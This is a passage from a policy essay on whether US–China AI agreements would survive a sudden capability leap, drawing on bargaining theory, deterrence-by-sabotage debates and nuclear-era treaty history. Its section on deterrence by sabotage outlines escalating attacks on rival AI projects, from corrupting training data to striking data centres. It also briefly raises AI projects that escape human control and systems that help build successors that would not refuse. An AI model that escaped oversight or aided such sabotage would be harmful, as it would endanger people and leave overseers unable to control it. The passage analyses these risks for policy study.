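Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over strategic territory. It needs four conditions, which fit AI agreements unevenly:

- The parties cannot bind themselves to a future division of what they are bargaining over. This is true of the United States and China, since no court can compel either to keep a limit on compute.
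- Each party can use some form of power to lock in a share. A victorious war may do this, but leaving an AI agreement may lock in nothing.
- Using that power destroys part of what is at stake. A war does so on a huge scale, a cyberattack on a much smaller one.
- The balance of power shifts over time, as it would in a leap.

Even when a rising state cannot promise restraint, the bargain fails only if the shift in power is large and fast. Powell compares the shift in a single period with the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. If the shift is smaller than the surplus, the rising side can still concede enough to keep its rival from fighting.

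### A case with two periods

Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A fight reduces each side's payoff by *c*, and the winner takes the prize from then on. The declining side would win with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second.

value of fighting now = 2p₁ − c

If the declining side keeps the peace, the rising side can give it at most the whole prize in the first period. In the second period, the rising side will offer only p₂ − c, just enough that the declining side gains nothing by fighting.

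value of peace = at most 1 + p₂ − c

The bargain therefore fails when 2p₁ − p₂ is greater than 1. The cost of fighting does not affect this condition because the declining side bears it either way, as damage now or as a worse offer later. The numbers below assume a cost of 0.2.

| | Chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | Chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting now | 1.2 | 1.2 |
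| Most it can get in peace, first period | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| What it will get in peace, second period | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Most it can get in peace, in total | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Result | The bargain fails | The bargain can hold |

When the chance falls to 0.3, both sides would still prefer some deals to fighting. If the declining side received 0.7 in each period, it would get 1.4 in total instead of the 1.2 it would get from fighting, and the rising side would get 0.6 instead of 0.4. But both sides know in advance that once the second period came, the rising side could offer 0.1 instead of 0.7, and the declining side would have to take it.

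The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a fight costs less than 0.4. If it costs 0.4 or more, the bargain can hold however far the declining side's chances fall, because getting the whole prize now and nothing later is at least as good for that side as fighting. The second is that the rising side can hand over the whole prize in the first period. If it could hand over at most 0.8, even the fall to 0.5 would break the bargain.

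The result also depends on which side gets the second-period benefit of avoiding a fight. The calculation follows Fearon in giving all of it to the rising side. In Powell's version, the declining side keeps it, and the bargain fails only if 2p₁ − p₂ is greater than 1 + 2c. With a cost of 0.2, the fall from 0.7 to 0.3 would no longer break the bargain. So the model does not predict that every large shift ends in a fight.

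Powell also considers patient states that expect to bargain indefinitely. If a war would destroy a share *d* of everything at stake, the shift in the chance of winning has to exceed d/(1 − d) for war to make sense. That is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, and 50 points if it would destroy a third. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. A deliberate nuclear war over AI therefore makes little sense in this model, but less destructive hostile acts might make sense.

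### Leaving, racing or sabotage

For a party to an AI agreement, "fighting" could mean leaving, racing or sabotage. Leaving is the easiest but does nothing to stop the leader. It helps only if the agreement was holding the follower back, for example by capping compute that the follower could have used to make up for weaker methods. Racing, inside or outside the agreement, could keep the follower's position from declining, but it would take money and raise the risk of accidents. Only sabotage acts on the leader directly, and it invites retaliation.

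None of these settles the matter as a decisive war might. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is especially strong for AI. In the hypothetical compute-cap case, sabotage that stopped the leader's work for seven months, right after it discovered the faster method, would let the follower catch up. But the leader would still know the method, and seven months after restarting it would have its old lead back. The follower would have to strike repeatedly, or use the pause to find or steal the method.

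This weakens the case for acting early. A follower gains from preventive action only if it can use the delay for something lasting, such as catching up or getting better terms.

### An expected leap and a true surprise

Arguments that a leap destroys cooperation often fail to separate leaps the follower expects from leaps that surprise it. If the follower expects a leap, it is still in the first period of the model and has strength it will soon lose. The danger to the agreement then comes before the leap, and the follower is more likely than the leader to break it. If the leap is a surprise, the first period is over by the time the follower learns of it. The follower's chances have already fallen and it has no advantage left to protect, so in the model it accepts whatever the leader offers. Whether the agreement survives then depends mainly on what the leader chooses.

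Many real leaps would be partly surprising and partly foreseeable. In the compute-cap case, the discovery surprises the follower, but a well-informed follower could foresee that the real lead would then keep growing. A follower that learned of the discovery in the first month would have a strong reason to act quickly, while one that learned two years later would have much less left to protect. Early disclosure usually builds trust, but here it also gives the follower time for preventive action.

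Followers can rarely be certain that a leap will happen, which should make them more patient. Suppose a follower has a 0.7 chance of winning now and thinks a leap would cut it to 0.3. With a fighting cost of 0.2, acting now is the better choice only if the follower thinks the leap is more than 75 percent likely. A government that believed its survival was at stake would act at lower odds than this, since the worst outcome in the model is only losing the prize.

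*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short online essay, argues that uncertainty has the opposite effect. It expects governments to recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, which would push rivals to act before then. Both effects are plausible, because states have reason to wait if they doubt a leap will happen, but waiting for a clear signal is dangerous if they don't know when it will come.

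So far, the first kind of doubt probably dominates. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which reduces the risk of preventive war. They find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless activity. But they warn that this could change if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

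### What a leader could do to be believed

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles. A penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, because new leaders take office and power may change those who hold it.

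Most ordinary ways of showing good faith work poorly against these obstacles. A public pledge works if breaking it has consequences, but American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may have lost the means to retaliate. Spending money up front to prove sincerity is even weaker. An aggressive state plans to exploit its advantage later, so it has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack and would willingly spend the same amount.

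Patell and Guest think more highly of costs that a state gets back if it behaves well. The United States could, for instance, place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its word. This arrangement does not depend on voters or on the future strength of other countries, but the assets would have to be worth more than whatever the leader could gain by force.

A rising state could reassure its rivals most completely by making the harmful action impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and rivals would also need to know that the state had no secret system that would help. Even a system that refused to attack anyone could help invent technologies that made an attack possible, or help build a successor that wouldn't refuse.

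Patell and Guest doubt that these measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain both that the United States would gain overwhelming power and that it wanted to use it. But a rival may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States is close to it, or that the United States would use it this way. A government that gave each of these three claims an even chance, independently of the others, would put the probability of the whole threat at one in eight. Modest reassurance might then be enough to keep it from acting.

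The promise in this research, to give up conquest, is narrower than a promise to limit AI development. A leading state could give up conquest and still want to exceed a compute cap. However, a cap is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips every month. No one can test a promise about how a state will use future power until it has that power.

A rising state can also give away some of its new strength instead of promising not to use it. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' reason to attack. *The IAEA Solution*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, applies a similar idea to technology. The leader shares some discoveries, and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when technological leadership is very valuable,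 it works only if the gap between the two is within a certain range, and a leap could move them out of it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base restraint on threats instead of promises. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that might give its owner lasting dominance or escape human control. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each side knew that the other would disable such a project before it was finished, neither would attempt one.

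In the commitment problem, the threat is meant to stop the second period from arriving. Fearon notes that preventive war would be unnecessary if the declining side could commit itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms. MAIM would give the follower a standing means of making that commitment. Hendrycks and colleagues write, "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

A state could attack a rival's AI project in escalating steps. Spies would first learn what the rival is building. Insiders or hackers would then quietly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. If that were not enough, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then strike the building itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defence is impractical, because data centres above ground are exposed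 to missiles and building them underground could take three to five times as long.

Mazarr, a strategist at the research organisation RAND, rejects most of this in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify an attack, and there is no obvious point at which to launch one. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could also block the strike. Above all, he fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side nervously watching the other.

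Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because it depends on a constant readiness to strike first. In the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could still retaliate. He would prefer that states formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence and build infrastructure that can survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over racing or restriction.

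Other critics doubt that the standoff could last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence would slow AI progress but probably not halt it for good. If AI projects became well protected against hacking and other sabotage, the only deterrent left would be the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. They still see deterrence as promising, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seemed imminent, because, unlike a race, it slows both sides down.

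*Superintelligence Strategy* answers some of these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM mainly as a description of how superpowers already relate to each other, and they think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. To reduce misjudgement, they want states to make the steps of escalation clear, build data centres far from cities and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades. Patell and Guest quote a later response to critics, in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest reply that this overlooks the possibility of deliberately building trust.

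The proposed inspections and clear thresholds would help, but they would also make MAIM look more like an arms control agreement backed by a threat. The parties would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous project, and a leap from a new method might not look like a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful. It says stability requires that each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it, and notes that states could deliberately improve both abilities.

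Much of the dispute is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields. If he is right, no single step may be large enough to meet Powell's condition, and the parties can keep adjusting their bargain. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI systems that speed up their own improvement and produce the sudden shift that Powell's theory requires. MAIM is most useful in that scenario, but that scenario would also leave the least time to decide on an attack.

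Experts still disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end.

### What rivals know about each other

Both sabotage and inspection require information about a rival, and more information does not always make states more careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state has a level of capability and chooses how much to invest in safety. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety investment. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it invested in safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states.

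A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives both states 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser's payoff falls somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the two states are. For bitter enemies it might be 0.1, which makes a rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster, so taking risks to win looks reasonable. For friendly states it might be 0.8, so cutting corners on safety makes little sense.

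The effect of knowing a rival's capabilities depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the model's formula, a performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and an 88 percent chance when it is 10. States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge.

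A leap that widens the gap would therefore be less dangerous if the other side knew about it, because both would have less reason to rush. But if a leap brought the follower level with the leader, revealing it could lead both to race recklessly, particularly if AI systems that help build their successors turned small leads into large ones. The model includes no treaty and no option of attacking the rival, so it is more informative about how carefully states would race than about whether they would leave an agreement.

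*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a less reassuring result for a laggard that is not too far behind. In its model, states can either deploy a technology early at greater risk or wait until they understand it better. A laggard that is very weak or only moderately hostile waits unless it catches up with the leader. A capable and highly hostile laggard cuts corners to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if that laggard catches up with the leader.

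China lags the United States by about seven months on average and has a strong sense of rivalry, so it may already be close to that dangerous position. A very large American leap could discourage Chinese developers from gambling, while a moderate one could make them more reckless. A moderate leap may therefore strain the follower's compliance with an agreement more than an overwhelming one would.

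### Why a leader might stay

A leader that expects its lead to be short has reason to keep its word, since it will soon be dealing with equals again, unless the lead could give it a permanent advantage. Fearon compares the extreme case to two gunslingers who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. The prospect of future dealings cannot restrain them, because a dead victim cannot retaliate.

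Few leaps are likely to be that decisive. Patell and Guest point out that a state seeking lasting dominance over a nuclear power would have to limit the damage from retaliation to a tolerable level, which is technically very difficult. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon himself has since argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

But a short-lived lead can also tempt the leader to fight, because a leader that expects others to catch up is itself a declining power. The two-period bargain survives a fall in the leader's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 breaks it unless fighting costs at least 0.8. A very large but temporary lead may therefore be more dangerous than a moderate one, because the leader has more to gain by using it before it disappears.

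The danger from a leader's own systems is a stronger reason to stay in an agreement. A discovery that makes AI more capable does not necessarily make it easier to control, and Hendrycks and colleagues think developers would probably lose control of AI if they let it improve itself at full speed. The leader could take precautions without any agreement, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced in September 2026, but it cannot make a frightened follower take them too. An agreement that keeps the follower from cutting corners is therefore worth more to the leader after a leap than before, provided that the leader believes the danger is real and would rather lose its position than risk disaster.

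Dependence on other countries might also keep a leading state in the agreement. As Rendall and colleagues note, a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and a state with a better method still needs chips and customers. If a Chinese laboratory found such a method, it would still need computing power, and the United States could offer access to chips in return for continued restraint. Threatening to cut off supplies would be less effective, because the United States already withholds many of them. If the United States took the lead, it would face less pressure from China over chips, but it would still need Taiwan's factories and foreign buyers, whose governments may want the agreement to last.

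## What states did after breakthroughs in weapons

In 1945 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs but not enough uranium for the programme it planned. The best ore then known came from the Belgian Congo, and Britain, America's wartime partner, shared control over who could buy it. This dependence on other countries was not enough to preserve the atomic partnership with Britain. Within a year of victory, the United States was refusing to share most of what it knew about making bombs.

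Two other cases involve agreements between rivals. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which froze their numbers of missile launchers just as missiles were becoming able to carry multiple warheads each. In Washington in 1922, the main naval powers fixed ratios between their fleets. Japan accepted a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain, but later left the agreement.

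### The atomic partnership, 1943 to 1948

President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) before anyone had built an atomic bomb. They promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it against others or tell others about it without each other's consent. Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same part of the project would exchange what they knew. A joint Combined Policy Committee would approve, case by case, exchanges about the design and operation of large plants. Because the United States was bearing most of the cost, Churchill let Roosevelt decide what commercial benefits Britain would have after the war.

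The agreement had no end date and no exit clause, but its preamble mentioned only safety "in the present War", which left doubt about whether it would continue afterward. Roosevelt and Churchill settled this in a secret note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in September 1944. Under the note, full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not at first find their copy of the note.

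In November 1945 President Harry Truman, Prime Minister Clement Attlee and Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, describes the talks that followed. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and it wanted American know-how for them. The American negotiators objected that the UN Charter required members to register their treaties, that a published agreement might upset UN talks on controlling atomic energy, and that reactors in Britain would be exposed if war came. Truman finally told Attlee that the promised cooperation covered only basic science, not the design of plants.

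Canada had read the same phrase more broadly. Its embassy pointed out in a letter that Canada had given the Americans full information and that a US official worked permanently at its Chalk River plant. The letter is attached to Acheson's *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946), which adds that King had declined Attlee's request to take a strong position.

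The objection about registration looks weak in hindsight. In April 1946 Britain proposed simply recording the terms of cooperation in the committee's minutes, and the Americans replied that even this would have to go to the UN. But in December 1947, when the United States wanted British uranium, the committee agreed to put new terms in its minutes to avoid registration, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The record better fits Attlee's complaint that the Americans cooperated on raw materials, where they gained, and much less on information, where Britain would gain.

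The United States resumed talks with Britain because it needed uranium. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally, and Britain's share was piling up because it had no large plants to use it. Staff at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission calculated that without British ore the American plants could run at only a fraction of capacity. When talks opened, the British negotiators had instructions not to ship any of their stockpile. By January 1948 they had accepted that the United States would take all Congo production for two years and could draw on the British stocks as well. Britain also gave up its say over the use of the bomb. In return it got exchanges in nine areas, including health and safety and the design of some power reactors, but not the design of weapons. Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett told Congress that the information terms were "heavily loaded in our favor"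 (*Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, 1948).

The 1948 deal was formally a renegotiation, since both sides consented. But the new terms did not give Britain the equal partnership it had wanted in 1943, and the original agreement had failed the stricter test of survival. Britain had uranium that the United States badly needed, yet it still got poor terms, probably because it needed American money and protection even more. US officials had decided to keep economic aid and uranium separate, fearing that openly trading one for the other would discredit both. Lovett nevertheless opened the talks by warning that Congress, which was about to vote on foreign aid, might intervene.

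### What Congress knew

By then Congress had written the refusal into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed, as the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) record. The Act also strictly controlled information about weapons, and it made no exception for Britain.

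McMahon later said that his committee had not known about the wartime agreements. Churchill published the Quebec Agreement in April 1954, during a bitter parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1954). He told the House that he had shown McMahon the text and that McMahon had replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." Nine days later, he gave the date of this conversation as 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954).

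Hewlett and Duncan found that members of Congress first heard about the division of the Congo ore on 5 May 1947, nine months after the Act became law, and about Britain's veto over the bomb a week later. Attlee told Parliament in 1954 that he had had no reason to suspect in 1946 that Congress did not know, since he assumed the Truman administration had informed its senators. Churchill thought Attlee should have confronted the Americans with the document.

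It is much less clear that the outcome would have changed if Congress had known about the Quebec Agreement. The administration did know about it, and was already refusing to share plant designs months before the Act passed. When the leading Republicans on the atomic energy committee, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, learned of the British veto, they were outraged and wanted to use American aid to get rid of it. Fear of spies had also grown while McMahon's committee was at work. In early 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed atomic secrets to it.

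McMahon's private remark is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Churchill repeated it after McMahon's death, while trying to blame Attlee for the loss of American help. A few weeks after the conversation, McMahon had said publicly only that Congress might now rethink the situation in light of all the facts. The more generous reading has some support, since in December 1947 the full committee saw no reason to rule out exchanges with Britain that helped American security. An informed Congress might well have written an exception into the law. Congress's ignorance therefore probably helps explain why the ban was so complete and so hard to undo, but not why the United States stopped cooperating.

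This matters for AI agreements that a president makes alone. The US-Chinese incident channel of 2026 is public, unlike the Quebec Agreement, but Congress did not approve it and has no particular stake in keeping it. After a capability leap, Congress could restrict the sharing of technical information even if the president wanted it to continue.

### The return to cooperation in 1958

Britain built a bomb without American help and tested it in October 1952. The engineer Leonard Owen, quoted in the UK Defence Journal, called the McMahon Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it forced the British to think for themselves. But the British bomb did not restore the partnership, because the Americans were already further ahead. One month later they tested a hydrogen device hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Churchill told Parliament that the first authoritative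 account of the results came from an American congressman's speech in Chicago in February 1954, and that some of the facts in it had astonished him.

Cooperation returned after two events in 1957 whose effects are hard to separate. Britain began testing its own hydrogen bombs in May, and in October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which suggested that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach the United States. President Dwight Eisenhower had long thought the McMahon Act a mistake. Three weeks after the launch, he met Prime Minister Harold Macmillan in Washington and promised to ask Congress to change the act, which it did in the summer of 1958. The UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958) records that the two countries signed a new agreement on 3 July and that it took effect a month later.

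The order of events suggests that Sputnik mattered more to the timing than the British bomb did. Britain's first two-stage bombs, tested in May and June 1957, had disappointing yields, and its first clearly successful test came in November, after Eisenhower's promise. The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* argues that Britain's claim to have a hydrogen bomb was partly a bluff, though other historians consider the early devices genuine. If it was a bluff, appearing to catch up was enough, at least at first.

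The amended law, however, allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had made substantial progress of its own. The preamble to the 1958 agreement, which the UK Government quotes in a later amendment, states that both countries had made such progress. The condition continued to matter. Between 1963 and 1971, when Britain stopped testing, the United States withheld help on everything except basic technology, according to NonPro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024).

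A state that is behind in AI could find the British case discouraging. Britain took twelve years to regain access, and needed a large national programme, a common enemy and a sympathetic president to do it. Even then, it was not an equal again. From 1958 Britain manufactured hydrogen bombs from American designs, and according to the London Review of Books article, the United States gained substantial power over British nuclear policy, the reverse of what Britain had intended.

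### SALT I and missiles with many warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable warheads, or MIRVs, can strike several separate targets. The United States first tested such missiles in August 1968 and began to deploy them in 1970. The Soviet Union had none when President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I in Moscow in May 1972.

For five years, neither side would start building launchers for long-range land-based missiles, and each would keep its submarine launchers under a ceiling. This allowed the United States about 1,700 launchers and the Soviet Union about 2,350. The Americans accepted the lower number partly because the agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both.

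The United States and the Soviet Union had discussed a ban on MIRVs in 1970. The American proposal would have prohibited flight tests, which the United States had been conducting for well over a year, and required inspections on Soviet territory that Moscow was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet proposal would have prohibited production and deployment but allowed tests, so that Soviet engineers could catch up. Each side proposed a ban that suited its own position in the race, and neither tried very hard to find a compromise. The Pentagon had mainly justified MIRVs as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day as SALT I, tightly limited those defences, but the MIRV programme continued.

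Limiting launchers did little to contain the technology, as three of the main missile forces show. The figures for Poseidon and the SS-18 are approximate because the number of warheads per missile varied.

| Missile | Launchers | Targets at one warhead per missile | Targets with MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US, land) | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon (US, submarine) | 496 | 496 | about 5,000 |
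| SS-18 (Soviet, land) | 308 | 308 | about 3,100 |
| Total | 1,354 | 1,354 | about 9,700 |

The number of targets these forces could strike rose about sevenfold without any additional launchers. Multiple warheads also made striking first more attractive. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a missile in its silo. With one warhead per missile, it must use two of its own missiles to destroy one of the enemy's, but with ten warheads per missile, it can destroy five enemy missiles with one of its own.

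The Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. Its land-based missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more, so the US lead became a worry within a few years. Henry Kissinger, who had run the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs while there was still time to prevent it.

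Neither side withdrew from SALT I. When its five-year term ended in 1977, both announced that they would continue to observe it while they negotiated a successor. Whether it survived in a meaningful sense depends on its purpose. It stopped the rapid growth in Soviet launchers, which was what Washington most wanted in 1972. But if the aim was to limit how much each side could destroy, the two sides complied in form only.

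Once the Soviet Union caught up, it became possible to negotiate limits on MIRVs, but only high ones. In 1974 the two sides agreed in outline that each could have 1,320 launchers with multiple warheads, enough for most of what they already planned. They included this ceiling in the 1979 SALT II treaty, which the US Senate never approved. The first treaty to require cuts in strategic warheads was START, in 1991, more than twenty years after the Americans first deployed MIRVs.

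A compute cap has a similar weakness, since it limits chips as SALT I limited launchers. The history of SALT I suggests that a leader with a better method would be content to keep the cap, and that the follower might keep it too while working on the same method.

### The Washington naval treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the total weight of each country's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the parties agreed to build almost none for ten years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers the treaty relevant to AI because it put numerical limits on technology that did not exist yet.

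Japan's limit was 60 percent of the American one, and many of its naval officers thought this too low. They assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. A limit of 70 percent would have kept the US advantage below that threshold, at 43 percent (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), but the 60 percent limit allowed an advantage of 67 percent.

Japan signed anyway because Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō believed that it could not win a building race against American industry and would end up with a worse ratio without a treaty. Another reason was that the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic cables, so the US delegation knew that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent.

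No single breakthrough upset this balance. Aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers improved, and the navies competed in building cruisers because the treaty did not limit their number. Japan built nearly up to its treaty limits while the United States stayed well below its own for years, so by the early 1930s the real gap between the two fleets was smaller than the ratio implied. The 1930 London treaty covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and allowed Japan close to 70 percent of American tonnage overall but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers.

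That compromise split the Japanese navy. Opponents of the limits became the stronger faction after Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, and over the next few years they forced many of the admirals who had supported the treaties into retirement. Alliances have faced the same danger when power changed hands in a non-democracy. In March 1934 Congress authorised the US Navy to build up to its treaty limits, which meant that Japan's actual position would get worse even if every country obeyed the treaties.

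Japan demanded the same upper limit for all the main navies, and the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would withdraw from the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty allowed any party to end it after about fourteen years, with two years' notice and without giving a reason, so Japan left lawfully and at almost the earliest possible date. Finke notes that several parties had by then broken the limits in spirit or outright, but Japan did not need to cite a violation to leave.

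Japanese planners hoped to make up for having fewer ships by building better ones. They were already designing the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and they expected the Americans to be slow to match it because ships of that size could not pass through the Panama Canal. But in 1940 Congress approved an enormous expansion of the US fleet, and Japanese planners estimated that by 1944 their navy would fall to about 30 percent of American strength. This expected decline was one reason Japan went to war in 1941, while the balance was still tolerable. The decision is an example of the commitment problem, although the oil embargo and the war in China were at least as important in causing it.

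### Who left, and whether catching up helped

| | Atomic partnership | SALT I | Washington treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Allies | Rivals | Former allies becoming rivals |
| Source of the change in power | The bomb that the partners built together | MIRVs | Gradual building, then a US programme |
| Did the terms allow it? | Yes, it was the purpose | Yes, warheads were free | Mostly |
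| Who turned away first | The leader | Neither | The party with a lower limit |
| Outcome | Breakdown, then weaker terms | Compliance in form only | Lawful withdrawal |
| Effect of catching up | Helped restore cooperation after 12 years | Allowed talks, with high ceilings | Encouraged a demand for parity |

The United States abandoned its commitment to Britain, an ally, in the 1940s but kept its commitment to the Soviet Union, an enemy, in the 1970s, probably because the two agreements required different things. The Quebec Agreement obliged it to share knowledge, and it had more to lose by doing so as that knowledge became more valuable. Under SALT I, it only had to refrain from building launchers it did not need. For AI, this suggests that a capability leap would strain a duty to share safety methods or give access to models more than it would strain a cap that the leader's new method has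 made easy to meet.

States sometimes stay in a treaty that gives them a lower limit. The United States was allowed fewer launchers under SALT I and stayed because its warheads and bombers made up for the difference. Even so, the Senate insisted in 1972 that any future treaty give the country equal numbers. Japan was compensated with a ban on fortifications, but its new naval leaders no longer thought this was enough. If an AI agreement gave China a smaller compute allowance than the United States, Chinese leaders would probably want something lasting in return, and a later government might still reject the bargain.

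In all three cases, the decisive gains came from actions that the agreement allowed. The parties did not need breakout to change the balance, though breakout is a real problem.

Three cases can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. These are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, and agreements that absorbed a new technology without trouble attract less attention. Other cases would give a different impression. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a ban, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb, but the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals grew stronger as industry found substitutes. The outcomes of the three cases in this section also had other causes, such as the end of a war, a spy scandal and the rise of militarism in Japan. The alliance figures are a better guide to the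 size of the risk.

### Where AI differs

All of these cases moved more slowly than AI does. Britain tested an atomic bomb seven years after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested MIRVs about five years after the United States. A battleship took at least three years to build. In AI, the American lead is seven months, and Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. Congress needed a little over seven months to pass the McMahon Act, so a follower in AI might catch up before the leader's legislature could pass a law cutting it off. An estrangement like the twelve-year one between the United States and Britain could therefore be much shorter. But negotiation would also have to speed up. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, and an AI agreement that took as long could be out of date by the time it was signed.

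Private developers are also largely missing from this history. The US government owned the atomic programme. Companies built missiles and many of the warships, but they built them to government orders, which a government could stop placing. AI companies build frontier models for their own customers and, as Finke points out, compete with rivals at home as well as abroad. A leap could happen in a company before its government understood it. Companies could also press to keep an agreement or to end it. Anthropic and OpenAI might press to keep one if they wanted protection from competitors while they slowed down, while companies might press to end one because its limit was reducing their sales. Japan's navy had comparable influence on its government, but it was part of the state.

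The cases differ more in how easily a rival could copy the weapon. Japan could not steal a battleship, and the Soviet Union had to design and build its own MIRVs even where it knew what the Americans were doing. The atomic partnership is closer to AI. British scientists who had worked in the American programme took home what they had learned, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Hewlett and Duncan place Fuchs in the British delegation at a Washington conference in November 1947, where the three wartime partners discussed which atomic information to release. But a country with the full design of a bomb still needed uranium, reactors and years of work, while someone who steals the files of a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it.

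Easy copying would shorten a leader's advantage, which favours staying in an agreement. But it would also give the leader a strong reason for secrecy, as the spy scandals gave Congress. The parts of an AI agreement that open models to foreign experts, such as joint testing, would probably suffer first, even if both sides kept to a limit on chips.

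## What inspectors could see and what they would miss

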